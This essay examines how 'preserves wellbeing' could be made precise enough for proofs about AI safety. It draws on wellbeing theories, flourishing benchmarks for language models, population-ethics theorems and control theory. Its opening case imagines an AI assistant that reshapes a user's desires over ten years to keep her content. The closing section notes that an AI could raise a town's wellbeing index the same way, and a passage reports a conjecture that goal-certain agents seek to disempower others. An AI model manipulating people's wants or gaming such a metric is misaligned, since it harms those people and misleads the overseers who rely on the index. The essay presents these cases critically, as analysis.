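Philosophers have several theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and these lead to different answers in the following imaginary case. Mara has an AI assistant whose developers trained it to keep its users content. She used to be unhappy mostly when she wanted things she couldn't easily have, so the assistant steers her away from wanting them. It never mentions the cello she was struggling to learn, it plays down news from friends who have moved abroad, and it praises quiet evenings at home. After ten years, Mara wants a warm flat, her favourite programmes and the assistant's company. She has all three and enjoys them. Has the assistant preserved her wellbeing?

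The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Under hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures mainly by their duration and intensity, and by that measure Mara may be doing better than ever. John Stuart Mill added that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and he used the choices of people who had experienced both to decide which. Mara has experienced both and now chooses television, but Mill probably would not accept her as a judge, because the assistant shaped her preference.

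The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would make you feel that you were writing a great novel, or doing anything else you liked, while you were actually plugged into a machine. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests they want more from life than pleasant feelings. Mara's flat is real, so the example doesn't apply to her directly, but someone who would refuse the machine may also think she has lost something.

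Under desire theories, wellbeing consists in getting what you want. The simplest version counts only current desires, and Mara's are all satisfied. Another version adds up satisfied desires over a whole life, so the assistant could raise Mara's wellbeing by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit illustrates the problem with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes anyone who starts taking it wake up every morning with a strong desire for more. The supply is free and unlimited, so an addict would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet hardly anyone would think this made the addict's life better. A third version gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which explains why most of us have no reason to take the drug. It doesn't help in Mara's case, because the assistant has changed those desires too.

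A more demanding version counts what Mara would want if she knew all the relevant facts, which might include playing the cello. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a true desire theory can count only desires a person actually has. If Mara no longer wants to play, returning to the cello would not benefit her on this theory, even if she would want to once she knew more. A theory that still counted it as a benefit would be an objective list theory.

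On objective list theories, wellbeing includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, which are more than just enjoyment or getting what one wants. Mara has lost some of both, so by this standard the assistant has not preserved her wellbeing. Critics find these theories elitist because they can imply that Mara is wrong about what is good for her. Some philosophers compromise by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On that view, Mara is worse off than when she enjoyed her friends, but bringing them back would help only if she came to enjoy them again.

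A proof also needs the list itself, and theorists disagree about what belongs on it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* criticises "objective list" as an incoherent category for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

### Capabilities

In the 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen proposed focusing instead on what people are actually able to be and do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he calls states such as being well nourished "functionings", and a person's "capability" is the set of valuable functionings she has real access to. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat.

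Sen was partly responding to the problem of adaptive preferences. People in harsh conditions may stop wanting what they can't expect to get, and then report that they are satisfied. His examples include landless labourers and overworked servants, who really did have few options. Mara's case is harder because the assistant changed her wants but may have left her options alone. The cello is still in the cupboard, and her friends would still answer the phone. If capability means the options she could take up, she has lost nothing. To show otherwise, we would have to argue that a person lacks real access to a life she has been led never to consider.

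Sen leaves the choice of valuable functionings to public reasoning and democratic decisions. If everyone in Mara's town has the same assistant, they might agree that a warm flat and good television are what matter. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* raises the related problem that the approach sometimes amounts to a desire theory and then has to deal with adaptation too.

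Martha Nussbaum avoids this by listing ten central capabilities and, as Robeyns explains, arguing that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. The assistant has arguably weakened Mara's practical reason, a capability on the list that includes being able to reflect critically on how to live. Sen objects that a philosopher's list ignores the values people may come to hold and the role of democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of wellbeing. An author who defines safety as preserving capabilities therefore still has to choose the capabilities and the minimum levels.

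### What the measures omit

Researchers who need a numerical measure of wellbeing usually ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Mara would answer 10. The question is easy to ask and covers whatever a person cares about, but not how she came to care about it. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that theories equating wellbeing with life satisfaction are really desire theories about one's life as a whole. If so, they give the same answer about Mara as other desire theories do.

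The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index measures mood and energy. People rate five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful or having woken up rested, from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Multiplying the total by 4 gives a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements covers friends, money or freedom. A man who is ill and a man who is grieving for his wife could also get the same score, though we might not want an AI to stop the second man from grieving.

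The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends three priority questions in the latest edition of its guidelines on subjective wellbeing. It kept one about life satisfaction and one about whether the things people do are worthwhile, and added a third. Official statisticians in different countries now measure life satisfaction in much the same way, but the OECD finds less agreement on how to measure feelings and a sense of purpose.

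The OECD regards such answers as a complement to objective indicators, and its reports combine the two. According to DevelopmentAid's summary of some of the OECD's figures for 2023, a third of people had felt a lot of pain or worry the day before, almost a fifth reported financial difficulties, and between 4% and 14% felt lonely, depending on the country. A set of indicators like this omits less than a single number does, but it doesn't show whether wellbeing has risen or fallen overall when loneliness and incomes both rise.

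The Human Development Index does give an overall number, by combining life expectancy, schooling and income with equal weights. Including more than income matters because a country with a higher income can have a lower life expectancy. In 2010 national income per person was $9,812 in South Africa and $4,002 in the Philippines, but life expectancy was 52 years in South Africa and 72.3 in the Philippines. The index doesn't measure friendship or freedom, though, and what happened to Mara would not change it.

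### Scoring AI systems for flourishing

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested how well 28 language models support a good life, whereas most safety tests look for harmful outputs. The test covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some of its 1,229 questions have correct answers, such as exam questions on anatomy and nutrition. Others ask for advice, and a language model playing an expert in each dimension judges the reply using a list of 25 yes-or-no questions.

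The answers are weighted to give a raw score between −103 and 32.5. Negative scores become 0 and positive ones are multiplied by 100/32.5, so a raw score of 13 becomes 40. Hilliard and colleagues intend harmful and useless replies alike to get the minimum. A model that refuses to answer a suicidal teenager and one that encourages him would therefore both score 0. Anyone concerned with catastrophes needs to distinguish these two models, so a score like this can't simply replace a list of prohibitions.

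The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of three parts: the share of correct answers, the quality of advice on that dimension's own questions, and how well replies to other questions serve that dimension. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, with 72, but only 43 for faith. No model reached 90, which Hilliard and colleagues use as the standard for strong alignment but admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

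Including faith was also a choice. Six of the seven dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, directed the research, and the team added faith as the seventh. Without that dimension, o3's geometric mean would be about 78.

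A follow-up shows how much the definition matters. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, reduced the test to 807 questions and scored 20 models by two standards, one general and one Christian. For example, when a user asks how to forgive a friend, advice to forgive for one's own healing scores well by the general standard but poorly by the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than an obligation.

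| | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 78 | 61 |
| Average for faith | 79 | 48 |
| Average for health | 80 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 85 | 63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 70 |

Adding requirements to a test usually lowers scores, whatever outlook the models have, so the lower scores are weak evidence for the secular outlook that Skytland and colleagues infer from them. The change in ranking is more informative. Grok 4 shares first place by the general standard, while Qwen3 comes first by the Christian one, so a buyer who wanted the model that best supports flourishing would have to choose a standard first. Even the general standard isn't stable. o3 scored 84 on the revised questions and 72 on the original ones, and most of that difference presumably comes from changes to the test.

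Both tests score replies to single questions and do not track what happens to the people asking. Skytland and colleagues worry about "formation", in which many replies gradually influence a person's moral outlook though none of them breaks a safety rule. Mara's assistant works this way. Each evening's advice could be kind and sensible enough to score well, and neither test would detect what ten years of it had done.

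### Six choices

An author who has chosen a theory and a measure still has to make several decisions before "preserves wellbeing" has a definite meaning:

- **Whose wellbeing counts?** It might be the AI's users, everyone alive, future people, or animals as well.
- **Which dimensions?** Leaving out faith raised o3's score by six points.
- **What weights?** Health and friendship might count equally, or one might count more.
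- **What baseline?** "Preserves" can mean that people do as well as they did last year, as well as they would have done without the AI, or as well as they are entitled to.
- **What threshold?** A fall of 0.1 points might be acceptable, or no fall at all, or any fall that leaves people above 5.
- **Average or worst-off?** A gain for one person might or might not make up for another's loss.

To see how much depends on these choices, suppose an AI affects only two people, Ana and Ben. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, Ana starts at 8 and Ben at 4, which we write as (8, 4). After a year their scores are (9, 3), and after another year they are (7, 6). Has the AI preserved their wellbeing?

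| Rule | First year: (8, 4) to (9, 3) | Second year: (9, 3) to (7, 6) | Both years: (8, 4) to (7, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total must not fall | Yes (12 to 12) | Yes (12 to 13) | Yes (12 to 13) |
| The lowest score must not fall | No (4 to 3) | Yes (3 to 6) | Yes (4 to 6) |
| Nobody's score may fall | No (Ben loses) | No (Ana loses) | No (Ana loses) |
| Only Ana counts, and she must not lose | Yes (8 to 9) | No (9 to 7) | No (8 to 7) |
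| Everyone must end at 3 or above | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Raising the threshold in the last row from 3 to 4 changes the first year's answer to no. Changing the baseline can matter as much. If Ben was ill and would have fallen to 2 without the AI while Ana stayed at 8, then (9, 3) is better for both than (8, 2) and satisfies even the rule that nobody may lose.

The last column also doesn't show the year when Ben's score was 3. Under the lowest-score rule, the AI preserved wellbeing over the two years but not over the first year. A definition must therefore specify whether the rule applies at every moment or only at the end.

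Adding scores also assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same. If we square every score, each person's years stay in the same order, but the totals change from 12, 12 and 13 to 80, 90 and 85, so the highest total is now the second rather than the third. Comparing the lowest scores gives the same verdicts after squaring, so that rule is safer to use with survey answers, although it still assumes that Ana's 4 and Ben's 4 mean the same thing.

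### When no ranking will do

A powerful AI could also affect how many people exist, for example by planning cities or allocating fertility treatment. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that this creates a deeper problem than finding the right weights. He relies on theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest one he presents is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. To illustrate it, let 0 be the level below which a life is not worth living, and consider four populations:

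1. A thousand people at level 100.
2. The same thousand at level 101, and a million more people at level 1.
3. 1,001,000 people at level 2.
4. 1,001,000 people at level 3.

Four conditions, all of which many people find plausible, determine how they compare:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make things worse. So population 2 is at least as good as population 1.
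- Given some well-off people, there is a larger number of badly-off people for whom an equal society slightly above the lower level would be at least as good as the unequal one. If a million is enough, population 3 is at least as good as population 2.
- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one, which is perfectly equal, is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better. So population 4 is better than population 3.
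- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If population 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as population 4.

The first three conditions together imply that population 4 is better than population 1, which contradicts the fourth, so no consistent ranking of all populations satisfies all four. Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense of a function that ranks every pair of outcomes.

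Eckersley considers several ways to avoid this problem. Training an AI on human choices doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because that ranking must also violate one of the conditions. Some philosophers give up a condition, for instance by accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree about it so much.

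He proposes making the objective uncertain. One version leaves some comparisons open, and he proves that at least two in the cycle must be open. If we left open only whether population 1 is better than population 4, the other three comparisons would still imply that population 4 is better.

The other version assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one probability is 1/n or more. An AI with such an objective could take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the next highest by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human.

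Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. The second seems doubtful, because an agent unsure what to aim for may still seek power to keep its options open.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes these theorems in its survey of obstacles to controlling AI. But the theorems are about what anyone could consistently want from an AI, and a government run entirely by humans faces the same conflict. They also don't apply to a standard that covers only people who already exist, since two of the four conditions compare populations of different sizes. But after a century, such a standard would exclude nearly everyone alive.

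"Preserves wellbeing" only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, which is much less than ranking them all, but this only partly avoids the problem. Suppose we accept the four comparisons and also hold that anything at least as good as an acceptable outcome is acceptable. If population 1 is acceptable, then so is population 2, and therefore 3 and 4. A standard that accepts the thousand very happy people and rejects the million whose lives are barely worth living is inconsistent with at least one of these assumptions.

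### What a range can settle

Some of these disagreements don't have to be resolved. Sen imagines four people who give literacy 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of the weight of health. They can still agree that one unit of literacy and two of health are better than two of literacy and one of health. If health has weight 1 and literacy has weight w, the first option is worth w + 2 and the second 2w + 1, so the first is better by 1 − w, which is positive for every w below 1. A proof could therefore assume only that w is between 1/5 and 1/2.

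Thresholds often work the same way. The scores (7, 6) pass any threshold up to 6, so people who would set it at 3, 4 or 5 all agree on this case. A range can also cover errors in measurement, or uncertainty about how Ben would have done without the AI.

People disagree in a different way about whether to judge by the average or by the worst-off person. Someone who objects to Ben's fall from 4 to 3 thinks that Ana's gain does not justify it, and so regards judging by the average as wrong rather than as a reasonable alternative way to make "preserves" precise. The two sides may still agree about a particular case. Over both years, the average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the lowest score from 4 to 6, so any weighted mixture of the two also rises. In the first year, the average stays the same but the lowest score falls, so the two sides disagree. An author then has to state one of the rules as a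 moral premise, which readers can reject.

Whose wellbeing counts is also a moral question, as is whether it is good to create more happy people. The baseline can involve both kinds of disagreement, because setting it may require an estimate of how Ben would have done without the AI or a moral judgment about what he is entitled to.

A range of thresholds can't settle Mara's case either. A hedonist might put her wellbeing at 9 and an objective list theorist at 3, so they would disagree at every threshold between those numbers. An author who wants to prove that some AGI can be safe could require it to satisfy both theorists, by keeping people content and preserving their knowledge and friendships. To prove that no AGI can be safe, an author would have to count wellbeing as preserved if either theorist is satisfied, and so would have to show that even an assistant like Mara's is impossible.

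## How can a proof use a broad definition?

An author who requires an AI to satisfy both the hedonist and the objective list theorist doesn't have to decide which of them is right. Control theorists and logicians have developed general versions of this strategy. Control theorists treat a standard as a broad set of acceptable states and ask whether anyone can keep a system inside it. Logicians consider every reasonable way to draw the set's boundary and ask which claims are true under all of them.

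### Acceptable states and their complement

Let K be the set of acceptable states of the world, and let x(t) be the state at time t. A positive definition of safety requires the world always to be in K, and a negative one requires it never to be outside K. These requirements are logically equivalent:

x(t) ∈ K for every t, if and only if there is no t for which x(t) ∉ K

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for keeping robots and other machines safe. It likewise treats the safe set as the complement of the set where bad things happen.

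Rewording a prohibition as a positive requirement therefore changes nothing unless it also changes K. It often does in practice, because nobody can classify every state in advance. Suppose a hospital has ten possible states. People have judged five acceptable and two catastrophic, but have never considered the other three, which include the state where every patient is sedated. An author who starts from the list of catastrophes will put the other eight states in K, including the three that nobody considered, while an author who starts from the list of acceptable states will put only those five in K.

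The guest list also has a drawback, because it would exclude a state in which the AI had cured a disease if nobody had thought to list that state. By the rule of direction, the five-state K suits a proof that some AGI can be safe, and the eight-state K suits a proof that no AGI can be.

The equivalence covers only requirements that apply at each moment, which are safety properties in Lamport's sense. These include a rule that compares people's scores with last year's, as long as the state includes last year's scores.

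### A town and its index

Suppose an AI runs a town's public services, and an index from 0 to 100 measures the residents' wellbeing. Each step lasts a month. Unforeseen problems can lower the index by up to 5 points a step. The town's staff need two steps to organise a response, but from the third step onwards they can raise the index by up to 5 points a step, which is enough to cancel each fall. If x is the index, w the fall and u the correction, then

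next x = x − w + u

where w is between 0 and 5, and u is 0 for the first two steps and between 0 and 5 after that. The index never goes above 100 or below 0. A state is acceptable if the index is at least c, the threshold. People place c anywhere from 40 to 60, but let us begin with a threshold of 60.

A town that starts at 62 is in K, but its index may be 57 a month later, before the staff can do anything about it. So it isn't enough to know that the present state is acceptable. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory deals with this problem. Its central concept is the viability kernel of K, the set of states from which it is possible to stay in K forever:

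Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : at least one course of events that starts at x stays in K forever}

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this to a lake beside a farm. A state is acceptable if the water is not overloaded with nutrients and the farmers can make a living. From some acceptable states, either the lake or the farmers' livelihood will later fail, even under the most severe controls. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes the same situation for machines, where a controller can avoid failure at the next step but not at every later one. The kernel is therefore generally smaller than the set of acceptable states, as *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes.

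This definition can be too lenient for a safety proof because it requires only "at least one course of events". That isn't a problem if the operator chooses everything that happens, as in a model without disturbances. But if the possible courses of events include lucky ones, a town at 62 is in the kernel because its index might never fall.

### Whatever the disturbances do

A safety proof usually needs the operator to succeed whatever happens. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a *robust* viability kernel for this purpose, the set of starting states for which at least one strategy keeps the system acceptable in every scenario. Control theorists also speak of a robust invariant set. A set R inside K is robust invariant if

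for every x in R, there is an available u such that, for every permitted w, the next x is in R

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters, because the operator has to act before knowing the disturbance. Suppose a diabetic patient's blood sugar must stay within a range 6 units wide, and the next meal may raise it by anything from 0 to 8 units. A doctor who knew the meal could match the insulin to it, but one who has to choose the dose first can't guarantee that blood sugar will stay in range, because whatever the dose, the result could vary by 8 units.

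To find a robust invariant set for the town, we have to include in its state the number of steps left before correction begins, d, as well as the index. The set is

R = {(x, d) : x ≥ c + 5d}

While d is 2 or 1, each step lowers the index by at most 5 and d by 1, so x is still at least c + 5d. Once d is 0, the staff can raise the index by 5 at every step, which cancels any fall. The town starts with d = 2, so any start of c + 10 or more is safe. Any lower start is unsafe because two falls of 5 would take the index below c before the staff could respond. If the threshold c is 60, the lowest safe start is 70.

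This guarantee depends on the index never falling by more than 5. If it could fall by 6, the staff would lose a point at every step after the second, and even a town that started at 100 could drop below 60 on the 31st step. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies this kind of limit in linear systems. It derives formulas for a size of disturbance at which no controller can keep the system within its target set. The formulas give only sufficient conditions, so smaller disturbances may also be too large for any controller.

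Disturbances can also be deliberate. Trodden and colleagues study an attacker who feeds false data into a control signal, and identify conditions under which the operator can't keep the system safe even after detecting the attack. A robust guarantee covers attacks as well as accidents, as long as the attacker can't cause disturbances beyond those the guarantee permits.

They also find that in unstable systems, where deviations grow by themselves, the critical size depends largely on how fast they grow, while the shape of K and the other limits matter more in stable ones. Suppose a deviation from normal doubles at each step, the operator can correct it by up to 3, and disturbances add or subtract up to 1:

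next x = 2x + u + w

From a deviation of 2, the operator can always bring the next deviation to between 0 and 2. From 2.1, the deviation can grow to 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and so on, with the excess over 2 doubling each time. The system can then leave K on the 7th step if K allows deviations of up to 10, and on the 14th if K allows deviations of up to 1,000. In both cases the largest robust invariant set contains only deviations between −2 and 2, so the larger K delays the exit by seven steps but doesn't make any more starting states safe. An impossibility proof about a system like this therefore hardly depends on how large a deviation K allows.

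### Barrier functions

Nobody can check infinitely many steps one at a time, so control theorists look for a condition that they can check at each state. Let h(x) be a margin of safety, a smooth function that is at least 0 exactly when x is in K. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system without inputs stays in K if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on the edge of K, where h = 0. (The slope of h must not be zero there.)

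A control barrier function extends the condition to states away from the edge, and to systems with inputs. The function h qualifies if, at every state under consideration, the operator can choose an input so that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. For example, let h = x − 60 and α(h) = h/10. An index of 80 may then fall at a rate of at most 2 points a month and an index of 65 at a rate of half a point, while an index of 60 may not fall at all. Below 60, α(h) is negative, so the index has to rise.

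If h is a control barrier function and its slope is not zero on the edge of K, any controller that obeys the condition and responds smoothly enough to changes in the state will keep the system in K. Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If K is closed and bounded, the slope of h is not zero on the edge of K, and some controller keeps the system in K, then h is a control barrier function on K. So the method covers every set of this kind that a controller could maintain.

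An engineer can use the condition as a filter, much as Melo and colleagues use their judge. The machine's ordinary controller proposes an input, and the filter passes it on if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest input that does. Melo and colleagues instead fall back on a standard output.

This version of the theory leaves out disturbances. When there are disturbances, the controller may keep the system only in a relaxed version of the set, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). Suppose disturbances lower the index by up to 0.3 points a month more than the controller allows for. The index can then fall to 57, where h = −3. It can't fall further because the condition there requires a rise of 0.3 points a month, which cancels the disturbance. An engineer who needs the index to stay at 60 or above should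 therefore put the barrier at 63.

The town changes in steps rather than continuously, but a similar margin, x − c − 5d, works. It accounts for the delay before the staff respond, during which the simpler margin x − c can become negative. If the staff correct by 5 as soon as they can, the margin x − c − 5d changes by 5 − w at each step, except when the index is at its maximum of 100 and can't rise further. The margin doesn't shrink in either case.

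### Every admissible sharpening

So far the threshold has been a fixed number. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, explains how to reason when it isn't fixed. On his account, known as supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

An admissible sharpening must leave the clear cases unchanged. In the town, everyone agrees that an index of 60 or more is acceptable and an index below 40 is not, so each threshold from 40 to 60 gives an admissible sharpening.

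A sharpening also has to respect logical connections between borderline cases. Indices of 45 and 55 are both borderline, but "45 is acceptable and 55 is not" is false on every sharpening, because 55 meets any threshold that 45 meets. "45 is acceptable and 55 is acceptable" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. Both sentences join two borderline claims, yet only the first is false. Fine uses similar examples to argue against logics that add a third value, "indefinite", to true and false and that work out the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts.

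The table shows this method applied to the town, with the original staff and with weaker staff who can correct by only 3 points a step.

| Threshold | Lowest safe start if staff can correct by 5 | First step on which a start of 100 can fall below the threshold if staff can correct by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 28th |
| 50 | 60 | 23rd |
| 60 | 70 | 18th |

With the original staff, a start of 70 or more is safe on every threshold, and a start below 50 is safe on none. In between, whether a start is safe depends on the threshold. For example, a start of 62 is safe exactly when the threshold is at most 52.

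The weaker staff lose up to 2 points at every step after the second. A town that starts at 100 can be down to 90 after two steps and to 94 − 2n after n steps, which is 58 after 18 steps and 38 after 28. A town that starts lower can fail sooner. So no start is safe on any threshold, and we can prove this without deciding where the threshold lies. The index might still stay high by luck, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

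The weaker staff can still promise that a start of 100 will stay acceptable for at least 17 months under every threshold, and for 27 under the most lenient one. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* uses the term "viability core" for the states that can last longest in a set when no state can last forever. Here the viability core is a start of 100, and 17 months may be long enough to train better staff.

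A proof can use this method because classical logic still works. Fine points out that a classically valid argument is valid on each sharpening, so if its premises are true on every sharpening, its conclusion is too. This means one ordinary proof is enough, in which c is an unknown number between 40 and 60 and must stay the same throughout. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a file for the proof-checking language Lean, adapts Fine's framework to thresholds.

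### Objections to supervaluationism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes a worry about how supervaluationists use the word "some". To resolve the sorites paradox about childhood, they accept that childhood ends on some exact day, although no particular day is the right one under every way of making "childhood" precise.

This matters when somebody has to choose a design. Suppose a town's residents would score 80 for health and 40 for friendship under AI design A, and the reverse under design B. A design counts as safe if the weighted average of its two scores is at least 60. If health has weight p and friendship 1 − p, A scores 40 + 40p and B scores 80 − 40p, so A is safe if p is at least 1/2 and B is safe if p is at most 1/2. "At least one of these designs is safe" is therefore true for every weight, but neither design is safe for every weight, so an engineer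 who reads the proof still doesn't know which to build. A useful proof that some AGI can be safe should identify one system that is safe on every sharpening.

According to the encyclopedia, supervaluationists also have to give up some familiar rules of inference. One is conditional proof, in which we derive B from A and conclude "if A, then B". Fine's discussion shows how the word "definitely" causes this problem. If "a start of 62 is safe" were true on every sharpening, "a start of 62 is definitely safe" would be too, so the second sentence follows from the first. But "if a start of 62 is safe, then it is definitely safe" isn't true, because with a threshold of 45 its first half is true and its second half is false. An author can avoid the problem by leaving "definitely" out of the proof and stating the range of thresholds as an ordinary premise.

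The proof depends on the range of thresholds but not on Fine's theory of truth, which other philosophers reject altogether. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think that vague words already have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. They can still accept the results about the town, because a start of 70 is safe wherever the boundary lies between 40 and 60.

### Inner and outer approximations

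Few standards are as simple as a threshold on one number. The general method is to find two sets that enclose the disputed one:

K_in ⊆ K ⊆ K_out

K_in contains the states acceptable on every sharpening, and K_out contains those acceptable on at least one. In the town, K_in contains the states with an index of 60 or more, and K_out those with an index of 40 or more. A strategy that keeps a system in K_in also keeps it in K, and a strategy that keeps it in K also keeps it in K_out. If nobody can keep the system in K_out, nobody can keep it in acceptable states on any sharpening.

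When sharpenings aren't nested, a system can fail on all of them without leaving K_out. Suppose residents alternate each year between the results of designs A and B, and the standard is now a weighted average of 65. Someone who gives health a weight of 0.8 accepts A's years (72) but not B's (48), and someone who gives it 0.2 accepts B's years but not A's. With equal weights, every year scores 60 and fails. Every year is in K_out because somebody accepts it, but no weighting makes every year acceptable. An author should check each weighting separately, because checking only K_out would miss this failure.

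Even when K is exact, finding its largest robust invariant set can be hard. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) describes a standard procedure that approaches this set from outside. It starts with all of K and repeatedly deletes every state from which no available input guarantees that the next state will be in the remaining set.

For the original staff and a threshold of 60, the first round deletes starts below 65. The second deletes starts below 70, because one fall from one of these could lead to a state that the first round deleted. A third round deletes nothing, so the remaining set is the largest robust invariant set.

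For the weaker staff and a threshold of 40, the lowest surviving index once correction has begun is 42 after one round and rises by two with each further round. After 31 rounds it would have to be 102, so no states are left. Each round deletes only states that are certain to be unsafe, so an empty set proves that no controller can succeed.

Stopping early proves much less. No state is safe with the weaker staff, but a town with an index of 50 and correction under way still survives after five rounds. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) makes the same general point about outer approximations, which show roughly where the invariant set lies but are not themselves invariant, so a controller can't rely on them.

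To prove that a system can be safe, we need an inner approximation instead. Any robust invariant set inside K will do, even if it isn't the largest. Similarly, *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains that the viability kernel is the union of all the viable sets inside K, so each of them approximates it from within. To prove that a start of 80 is safe on every threshold, an author could use only states with x ≥ 65 + 5d, which satisfy every admissible threshold with 5 points to spare.

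Rungger and Tabuada offer methods for computing both inner and outer approximations. The inner method adds a small extra disturbance to the calculation, so that the resulting set is robust invariant for the real system. The outer method either returns an empty set or finds an invariant set for a slightly relaxed problem, which allows small violations of K and slightly larger inputs. In the town, a relaxation of 1 point might guarantee only an index of 59, and might require corrections of up to 6 from staff who can manage only 5. Computation can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so a valid method may be impractical for a complicated system.

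### When the range is too wide

If one reader insists on a threshold of 95, a start must be at least 105 to be safe on every sharpening, which is impossible. Likewise, no start can be safe on every sharpening with any other threshold above 90. If another reader accepts a threshold of 5, only starts below 15 are unsafe on every sharpening. With both thresholds in the family, whether a start from 15 to 100 is safe depends on the threshold used, even with the original staff.

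An author can reply that some thresholds aren't admissible. If a town where people are clearly doing well has an index of 80, a threshold of 95 misclassifies it. But the author has to justify excluding a threshold by using cases that readers accept, and can't exclude it just because it makes the proof fail.

The author can also state exactly which thresholds the result covers. Both readers can accept the theorem "A start of 85 is safe on every threshold up to 75", though it does not cover the threshold of 95 that one of them insists on.

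Engineers can also improve the system. If the staff could respond after one step instead of two, a start of 100 would be safe on every threshold up to 95. A proof that fails on the strictest sharpenings may therefore show how much faster or stronger the corrections need to be.

### Where does the range end?

The range from 40 to 60 has exact ends, so a critic may ask why 60 is an admissible threshold if 61 is not. This problem is called higher-order vagueness, because "borderline case" has borderline cases too. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

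We can apply the method again if people agree only that the highest admissible threshold lies from 58 to 63. A start of 73 is then safe wherever in that range the threshold lies. But 58 and 63 are exact numbers too, so the critic can repeat the question. Fine finds no natural place to stop, although he says that we seem to have no intuitions beyond the second or third order of vagueness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, pointing out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people also avoid repeating "million", because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless. The defenders seem right on this point, since the rarity of a phrase is weak evidence that nothing fits it.

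A proof can use any range that includes every admissible threshold, so the author doesn't need to know exactly where the admissible thresholds begin and end. If the proof uses 30 to 70, a start of 80 is safe on every threshold in that range, and the result remains true if some of those thresholds turn out to be inadmissible. However, the extra width means that the proof no longer applies to starts from 70 to 79. Fine makes the related point that a classically valid sentence is true on all complete sharpenings, whether or not it is clear which of them are admissible.

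The result about the weaker staff depends even less on the ends of the range. Their index can reach 0 on the 47th step, which is below every positive threshold, so we don't need to know the lowest admissible threshold to conclude that the weaker staff can't guarantee safety.

Fine later changed his view of vagueness. According to the encyclopedia, he argued in 2020 that no case is borderline in itself. In his view, when a series runs from clear cases to clear non-cases, we have to suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular place. He also rejected a principle of classical logic that would imply a sharp cut-off somewhere in the series. If he is right, we can't assume that "acceptable" has an exact threshold between 40 and 60. Neither of our results needs that assumption, because a start of 70 keeps the index at 60 or above, where everybody agrees that it is acceptable, and under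 the weaker staff the index can fall to where everybody agrees that it is unacceptable.

### When the index is wrong

All these results are about an index, whereas people care about wellbeing. A doctor who relies on body mass index has a similar problem and may classify an athletic boy as obese, because the index doesn't distinguish fat from muscle. An AI could keep a town's index high by influencing what residents want, as Mara's assistant influenced her.

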